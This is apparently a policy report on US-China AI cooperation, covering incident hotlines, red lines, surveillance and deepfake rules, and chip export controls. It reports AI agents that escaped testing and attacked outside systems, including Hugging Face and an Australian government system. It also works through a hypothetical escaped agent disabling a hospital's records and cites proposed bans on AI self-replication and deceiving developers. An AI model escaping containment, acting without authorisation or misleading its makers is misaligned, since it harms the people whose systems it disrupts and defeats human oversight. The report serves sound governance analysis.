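Neither government gains anything when its own companies' agents escape. A company can contain its agents better by isolating the computers it uses for tests, having people watch the agents, and making sure that somebody can switch them off. These precautions take time and money but do not give a rival the lead, so the situation resembles the shared accident in the repeated game described earlier. A government would want the precautions even if its rival took none. The main weakness in this incentive is that the victims may live abroad, as in Australia's case, and a government has less reason to make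 its companies pay for precautions that mostly protect foreigners.

A slowdown is different because it affects who is ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers lead Chinese ones by eight months. If both countries stop training more capable models for six months and nobody cheats, the gap stays at eight months, and Beijing would worry about having agreed to remain behind for another half year. Washington would worry that Chinese developers might keep improving during the pause, perhaps by copying published methods. If they improved at half speed, they would gain three months and the American lead would shrink to five. If only the United States paused, its lead would shrink to two months.

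Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. The actual size of the gap is uncertain.

The two leaders also talk differently about how serious the danger is. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported in September that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. In Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". But China may not be more cautious in practice. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so nobody could switch off every copy.

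This disagreement matters much more for a slowdown than for containment. A minister who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand will probably not give up economic growth to prevent it, but will still want to keep escaped AI agents out of the country's hospitals.

### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because the two governments sent different kinds of people. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion moved to politics and trade, and Chinese officials also protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

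Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese side as more technical, with the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator in supporting roles. It suggests that China treated the dialogue as one part of a steadier relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

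The subject returned at the Beijing summit of May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Bessent's stated concern after the summit was people getting hold of powerful models, not models acting by themselves. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue and said they needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

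The July incidents therefore did not start the dialogue, but they seem to have changed its purpose. By the time Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, the United States was proposing an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). The evidence for a connection is mostly the timing, though analysts also used the OpenAI incidents to explain why such a system was necessary. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) instead attributed the American interest in talks to Washington's fear that it was losing the AI race.

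The US and China discussed AI as one item in a round of trade talks. Reuters had said to expect the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end, despite its headline. China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless called the discussion the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the negotiators left out chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the US proposal for an alert system.

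Trade officials are an unusual choice to host talks on AI systems that escape human control. Fudan University sees an advantage in this, since the trade teams meet often and give the two countries a fairly stable line of contact. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the work on AI, and the current trade truce is up for renewal on 10 January.

Trump and Xi accepted both the dialogue and the channel at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines from both.

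| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders agreed to use | "AI" |

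The differences are small. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so both apparently counted the New York talks as a first round. China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" on the name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

Neither the United States nor China defined an incident, named an agency to run the alert channel or set a date for opening it. When American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a hotline in 1963, they specified its cable route through Copenhagen and Helsinki. A week after the Washington summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something the United States was going to propose, presumably because the two sides had agreed on little beyond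 creating it.

### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American group, that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times. By then the agenda also included control over AI systems. Part of the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

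VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that people briefed on the preparations told Reuters the channel was not yet operational and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own, NDTV reported. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would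 be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The presidents discussed AI in November, and both governments could count that as the promised exchange. There is no public sign that officials held a separate session of the dialogue, compared their testing methods or opened the channel. Chinese officials do announce other meetings of this kind. An agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry published an account the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). But officials may have good reasons to be more secretive about AI than farm products, so they could have held a session privately.

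On the four-level scale, the two governments have made a stated commitment. They have promised in closely matching texts to talk and to build a channel. The channel is not yet a working mechanism, and the commitment does not limit what any AI system may do.

### What a warning would require

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes the test network and gets into the computers of a hospital in Wuhan. Doctors lose access to their patients' records. Chinese engineers trace the traffic to a data centre in Oregon. Officials in Beijing, who already accuse the US National Security Agency of hacking China, have to decide whether this is an attack.

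Washington can't warn anyone until the company notices the incident and reports it. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended. American reporting rules are also limited. California requires developers of frontier models to report certain critical incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, though it also covers some kinds of deception by a model. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, so Beijing might well hear from the hospital before Washington heard from the company. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious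 incidents.

The two governments also need a threshold for warnings. Triolo suggests a likely trigger is an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Under that rule, a warning would be due as soon as the company knew about the hospital. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, so the warning might come only when the records went offline. Under the American proposal, the test is a threat to national security, which an incident at one hospital might never meet. A low threshold would produce many trivial warnings, while a high one would delay the warning until Chinese officials had already drawn their own conclusions.

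An emergency channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a hotline for years. Senior officials are also poorly suited to staffing a channel overnight, and Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from each country's existing AI safety bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who endorse the idea without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up will get "a channel rather than a process". The two governments also agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An AI agent operating out of control in a military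 network would probably have to involve the officials responsible for both AI safety and military communications.

Then there is the question of what to put in the message. The Americans would want to say that their software did this and that nobody ordered it, but an attacker would say the same. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, that every accident leads to a warning, and that an attacker sends a false warning half the time. After a warning, the chance that it was an attack falls from one half to one third:

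(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If the warning has to include evidence that an attacker could fake only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. The company could supply such evidence by showing that it had stopped the agent at a stated minute, but the logs used to show this might also reveal how its model works. An agreed form could limit the message to the time, the systems affected, how to block the agent and whether it is still running. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

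On these assumptions, Beijing should conclude that it is under attack if no warning arrives. But if American companies notice only half of their accidents in time, the absence of a warning makes an attack and an accident equally likely. A channel that both governments trusted could therefore make an accident look more like an attack if companies didn't report accidents well.

The two sides would also need rules for what happens next. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules for nuclear accidents. Each had to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and the weapon's owner had to make every effort to render it harmless. Under similar rules, the American company in the Wuhan case would stop the agent and preserve its logs, and China would hold off retaliation for an agreed number of hours. Melanie Sisson of Brookings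 told VOA that if an incident involved nuclear command or similarly critical systems, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by companies | California's law; Chinese rules on cyber incidents | A national duty in the United States; a clear Chinese rule for agents that do damage abroad |
| Threshold | Proposals only | An agreed definition of an incident |
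| Staff on both sides | Contact between senior officials; AI testing bodies in both countries | Named offices with people on duty |
| Protection of secrets | Nothing published | An agreed form for messages and limits on their use |
| What follows a warning | Nothing published | Duties to stop the system, keep evidence and delay retaliation |

### Red lines and a slower pace

A warning channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Scientists from China and Western countries have argued for earlier limits at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to gain undue power. They also proposed that no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks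 by itself, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that others could verify.

More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, took the idea to the United Nations in September 2025 with a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and there is no sign that the major powers have begun negotiating an agreement.

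Red lines should be easier to accept than a general slowdown, because they prohibit behaviour that no government wants. They are still hard to draft. Developers already use models to help write the code for later models, so negotiators would have to decide how much supervision counts as explicit approval. The Hugging Face incident may already have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how much damage counts as serious.

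MacCarthy and Schonander think even red lines are too much for now, and that the two sides should first exchange information until they have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Triolo, by contrast, wanted the dialogue to define some red lines, and McGuire wanted constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. But McGuire himself said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that was possible given the relationship. This caution seems right for any limit on how capable models may become, but excessive for a rule that companies must contain the agents they test, since each government has reason to want such a rule at home anyway.

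Other appeals are about the speed of development. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. The executives may be sincere, but their companies could also benefit if a slower pace kept newer competitors from catching up.

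The Trump administration has mostly opposed such an agreement. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). By 20 November Trump was promising joint guardrails and said the technology "may be too super". He had recently replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technical outages, which may have affected his view. But he does not seem to have changed his mind about the speed of development, because in Shenzhen that week he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

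Chinese officials talk more about human control, but they have not offered to slow down either. The Chinese commentators in Asia Times argued that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Anyone who believes this is likely to see an American proposal for a pause as one more curb. Even a willing government would want inspections like those described earlier before it trusted a rival's pause.

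### Opening the channel to others

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would exclude Russia and Australia, even though an American company's agent has already been in an Australian government system. In September, a reporter asked Guo whether the US-China dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He called exchanges with the United States an "important pathway" but maintained China's preference for the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A warning system that included more countries might satisfy both Beijing and Washington if it only passed on messages and had no power to regulate anyone.

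Separate lines between every pair of governments would become unmanageable as more countries joined. Five countries would need ten lines, and twenty would need 190. With a shared hub, twenty countries would need only twenty lines. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents provides for such a hub. A state must notify any country that the radiation may affect, and it can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

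MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the dialogue could grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries, as long as it stayed strictly non-regulatory. The existing network of AI safety institutes has the right kind of staff but was founded without China. The United Nations' directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents, which opened in 2024, may be a better starting point. More than a hundred states have named diplomatic or technical contacts, and Russia was among its early advocates. Governments could add AI incidents to the directory without creating a new institution.

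The United States and China could help by publishing the form they use for their own warnings so that others could copy it. An early opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. But the United States, the host, has asked the group not to govern AI, so it would probably have to present a common form as a convenience rather than a rule.

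## Can they agree on harms to citizens?

No government wants an uncontrolled AI agent in its hospitals, but many want AI that can identify faces in a crowd. AI sometimes harms citizens because their own government is using it as intended, and a treaty against that harm would have to restrict the governments that sign it.

Governments also disagree about which speech to prohibit. Cloning a woman's voice to get money from her father is a crime in the United States, China and Russia, but a fake video of a president may be legal satire in one of those countries and a crime in another. Governments have therefore written many domestic rules on these harms, in which they can make exceptions for themselves, but few international ones.

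### Watching and sorting people

The EU's AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025, but police may still use it to look for missing people, certain suspects or an imminent terrorist threat. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, as EU Monitor notes. China has had a privacy law since 2021, and since June 2025 it has also required businesses to offer customers an alternative to a face scan. These rules restrict shops and landlords much more than the police, who can still use cameras for public security. The United States has no general federal law on face recognition, though some states and cities limit it.

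Siddiqui and colleagues compared American and Chinese documents and found that they overlapped least on privacy. The American texts put more weight on technical ways to use data without exposing the people in it. Better technical tools would not settle whether the police should have the data.

The two countries are closer on discrimination, at least on paper. Their documents list similar grounds for it, including ethnicity, sex and religion. But the Chinese developer Baichuan acknowledges that its models may not fully account for biases outside China. A test written in Beijing might well miss caste prejudice, for example. Even the EU, which has the most detailed rules, has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027.

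### Labels on AI-made content

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. According to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), services must put a visible label on AI-made content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms check for the hidden label when users post a file. If they find one, they tell viewers the content is AI-made, and if they find only traces of AI, they mark the content as suspected AI-made. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

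The EU requires similar hidden marks. Providers of new systems have had to add them since 2 August 2026, and providers of older systems since 2 December, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters. A voluntary code exempts from watermarking any text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

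The United States has no general federal duty to label AI content. A California law due to take effect in August 2026 requires large providers to embed their name, the system used, the time and a unique identifier in images, video and audio. They must also offer a free tool that reads these marks without revealing personal information about whoever made the file.

California's hidden label is much like China's, but the two governments want to know different things. Chinese users have to register under their real identities, so police could use the logs to identify whoever made an unlabelled video. China also bans AI content that it considers a threat to the state, even if it is labelled.

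Suppose someone uses AI to make a realistic satirical video of a national leader abandoning a sinking ship. In the EU, the maker may have to disclose that it is fake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. In California, the AI provider has to add a hidden mark to the video, but the maker has broad freedom to publish it. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian ban on deceptive AI-made election material on free-speech grounds. In China, the maker has to declare that the video is AI-made, and censors may still delete it.

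Engineers could probably agree on a common format for the hidden marks, and it would help people everywhere recognise fakes. The format should identify the AI system but not the user, so that it doesn't also help police find satirists.

### Sexual images and chatbots for children

The three sets of rules have much more similar aims on sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent.

| | European Union | United States | China |
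|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Bans pornography generally; a regulation on minors also bans making, sharing or possessing sexual material about them online |
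| In force since | 2 December 2026 | May 2025 for the crime; May 2026 for removal | January 2024 for the regulation on minors |
| Main target | Developers and organisations using AI | Publishers and platforms | Anyone making, sharing or possessing the material |

A developer breaks the EU rule if its image generator is meant for making such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without much technical work and the safeguards are inadequate. The mere possibility of misuse does not break the rule. William Fry suggests that terms of use alone would probably not be enough. A developer might also need to clean the training data and filter the results. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services,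 according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The governments still differ on which sexual images to ban. China also bans pornography made by consenting adults, which the other two allow. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors, partly because no child was harmed in making them, and Congress then passed narrower laws. A common rule would therefore be easiest to write for images of identifiable children.

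Governments also worry about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Since January 2026, California has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. The EU had already banned AI systems that exploit a child's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. China has also written rules for human-like chatbots. A December 2025 draft included a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required a guardian's consent before a child could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. But the draft also banned content that endangers national security, so it combined child protection with political censorship.

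### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to make its use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must protect privacy and equality, assess risks, and consider whether to ban certain uses. If a welfare office uses AI to decide that a claimant is cheating, the claimant should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. Each party must also set up independent domestic oversight and report to the other parties within two years. The convention creates no court or international inspectors.

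If an insurance company used the same software, the claimant's position would depend on the country. Parties to the convention must address the risks from private companies, either by applying its principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will apply the principles mainly through its AI Act. During the negotiations the United States reportedly wanted to leave companies out, and having two options made the final text easier for it to sign.

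An intelligence agency could avoid the convention altogether. Parties need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of national security interests", and it does not cover national defence. A person on the agency's watch list, for example, could not rely on the convention's right to information. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exception a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong because the agency must still obey existing human-rights law. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had wanted a narrower exemption and full coverage of private companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

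By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States, which signed under the Biden administration. Only the EU had ratified it, or formally agreed to be bound by it. The convention won't bind anyone, including the EU, until about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council.

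China and Russia cannot sign the convention, which is open only to the Council's members, the EU and the other states that helped draft it. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists the drafters, and neither country is among them. The Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. Other states can join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party. Ukraine has signed, and if it ratifies the convention, it could block Russia from joining.

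The preamble calls for a "globally applicable" framework but also opposes unlawful surveillance and censorship. China has not publicly shown interest in joining, and presumably would not welcome questions from other parties about its police.

### What "sovereignty" allows

Diplomats often get round such differences with the word "sovereignty", a state's right to run its own affairs. Suppose a declaration said that governments would protect citizens from harmful AI content "while respecting national sovereignty". An American diplomat could read this as barring any global regulator from telling American companies what to delete, while a Chinese diplomat could read it as barring foreigners from criticising China's censorship or helping people evade it. Both could sign without their governments having to change anything.

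In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asks states to respect each other's sovereignty and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Many Americans would support applying this principle to Russian bots in an election. But Beijing could also apply it to a foreign broadcaster that used AI to translate a report on Xinjiang into Chinese.

The Council of Europe's convention has a milder version of the same device, letting parties apply its principles in a way "appropriate" to their own legal systems. Any treaty among countries with different courts needs some flexibility like this, but it becomes a problem when the exception is so wide that no country can break the rule.

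Sovereignty doesn't help much either when a service crosses a border, and disputes over speech can divide allies too. The EU considers it normal to regulate American platforms that operate in Europe, but the Trump administration has called some of those rules censorship. In December 2025 the administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the rules, from entering the United States.

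On AI's effects on rights and speech, the United States, China and Russia have agreed only to general UN resolutions, which are no stronger than a joint statement. The main binding treaty on privacy and free expression dates from 1966. The United States and Russia are parties to it, but China signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. Russia still jails people for what they post online despite being a party, so another general promise about AI would probably achieve little.

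### Could narrow crimes stand alone?

The major powers already have binding rules on some narrow crimes. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to a UN protocol from 2000 that requires them to outlaw child sexual abuse material. It covers depictions "by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity, which seems broad enough to include AI-made images. All three have also joined the UN convention against organised crime, which covers many international fraud gangs. None of these rules was written for AI. UN bodies review how governments apply them, but there are no inspectors. No binding rule on intimate images of adults is in force among all three countries.

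Police in different countries can share a definition of fraud, but their governments still compete over suspects and money. No government defends thefts like the one in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-made versions of his colleagues. In a separate case, American prosecutors in October 2025 charged the head of a Cambodian business group with running scam centres and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin. The group denied wrongdoing. A Chinese state agency then accused the United States of obtaining the bitcoin by hacking, and in January 2026 Cambodia sent the group's head to China.

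Governments could use the UN cybercrime convention against critics abroad because it lets them request electronic evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison. In Russia, spreading "false information" about the army can carry up to 15 years. Russian police could therefore ask another country for the account records of someone who posted a video of a bombed hospital. The other country could refuse if it thought the case was political, but it might not realise this if the police called the suspect a fraudster. In 2022 a Russian court convicted the opposition leader Alexei Navalny of fraud over donations to his organisations.

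A shorter list of crimes would reduce this danger without removing it. Governments could agree to help only if the act is a crime in both countries and there is evidence that a victim lost money. The organised-crime convention already has a partial safeguard like this, because it applies to groups that seek a financial or other material benefit. Navalny's case shows that a government can still invent the victim, so a judge or independent official would need to be able to refuse each request.

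Child abuse material is easier to separate from politics, because governments can cooperate without naming a suspect. Investigators turn each known image into a digital fingerprint, and platforms block files that match. The method misses new AI-made images until somebody reports them. A government could also add the fingerprint of a banned political photograph to the list, and a platform that received only the fingerprint could not tell. In 2021, Apple planned to reduce this risk by scanning only for images listed by child-protection groups under at least two governments. It dropped the plan after privacy researchers objected to scanning people's phones, but the two-government test would work just as well for files on public platforms. If the two had to be the United States and China, Beijing could not get a photograph of the Tiananmen protests blocked unless an American group also listed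 it as child abuse.

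## How do commercial stakes change what governments can agree on?

Apple decided for itself whether its phones would scan for child abuse images. Most of the AI measures discussed so far would also depend on private companies, which train the models, run the data centres and employ the engineers who would be the first to notice an escaped agent.

Commercial interests affect an agreement in four ways. Limiting a product costs more if it earns a lot of money. Governments have to get information and equipment from the companies they want to limit. Inspectors might expose trade secrets as well as military ones. And companies sometimes ask for common rules, usually so that their competitors bear the same costs they do.

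### The price of restraint

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres, Fortune reported. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September.

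A pause in training would not wipe out this revenue, because companies could go on selling the models they have. The larger problem is that companies are building data centres in the expectation that better models will attract more customers, and a long pause could leave them paying for more capacity than they need.

The repeated game described earlier gives a rough idea of what this does to an agreement. In the shared-accident case, where cheating paid T = 5 and mutual restraint R = 4, the threshold for w, the weight on the next round, was 0.50 if each round brought a 25 per cent chance of detection. Suppose commercial value raises T to 9:

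(9 − 4) / [(9 − 4) + 0.25 × (4 − 0)] = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

A government with w = 0.9 still keeps the agreement, although the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from about 3 per cent a round to about 14 per cent. A government with w = 0.8, which thinks somebody may soon win the AI race, would have kept the original agreement but now cheats.

So money can make a danger that both sides fear almost as hard to manage as an arms race. The numbers are invented, though, so they aren't evidence that real profits are large enough to do this. The example also assumes that only the cheat makes the extra money. If companies could keep most of their sales under the agreement, R would rise too. With T at 9 and R at 8, the threshold falls to 0.33, lower than it was before the money was included. It therefore matters a great deal whether an agreement stops companies from selling. Isolating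 the computers used for tests hardly affects sales, but a ban on training better models would reduce them.

A company keeps the profit from its AI while the public in its country suffers much of the harm from an accident, so the company may want to cut corners on safety even if its government would rather it didn't.

### Three treaties and their industries

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and hairspray before scientists found that the chemicals destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for about a decade, but in 1986 it supported international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year.

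DuPont could afford to change its mind about limiting CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales. It was in a good position to develop substitutes, but these cost more and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. It also expected stricter American rules and preferred limits that its foreign competitors would have to obey too. Some Europeans suspected Washington of promoting DuPont's interests but signed the Montreal Protocol anyway. The Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join.

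The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 cost chemical companies even less, since nerve gas had no legitimate market, but the companies worried about inspections. During the negotiations, they advised their governments and let officials rehearse inspections at working plants. Under the final rules, a plant may cover sensitive equipment or keep inspectors out of a room, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions some other way. When the US Senate hesitated over ratification in 1997, the American industry association lobbied for the treaty. It estimated that staying out could cost its members about $600 million a year in sales, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined.

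The American drug industry gave no such support to the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. A drug company may spend years improving a strain of bacteria, and an inspector who took a sample would be carrying away the company's main secret. Inspectors could not just look for forbidden equipment, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants. But commercial secrets were probably not the decisive reason the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, since European governments were willing to accept it despite having large drug industries too.

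Frontier AI most resembles biotechnology. A model's weights, like a biotech company's improved strain, are the company's main secret, and anyone who gets a copy has the product. The same model can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Data centres are more like chemical plants, because inspectors can count the machines and measure the power supply without seeing the owner's software.

The ozone precedent is the most encouraging of the three but fits AI least well. AI companies would be limiting their main product, not 2 per cent of their sales, and nobody has a safer general-purpose substitute that works equally well. Biology may be a partial exception. If the filtering of training data described earlier also works on large models, a company that sells them might welcome a rule requiring the filtering.

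### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that China got 24 per cent of its AI computing power by renting it abroad and another 22 per cent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the chip historian Chris Miller puts the rented share at a fifth and says it could reach a third next year. The smuggling estimate must be especially rough because smugglers hide their sales.

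On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this kind of renting. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between two buildings. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers.

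Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Most advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil also need licences now, because the US government thinks traders there are more likely to divert them.

The rule had effects within weeks. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing other outlets, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia and that its competitor Zhipu might not release its next model until 2027.

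China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in semiconductors, so it chose to hold back a strong means of retaliation.

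American policy is less consistent than the new rule suggests. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for some chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). American companies have since received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, Udinmwen reported.

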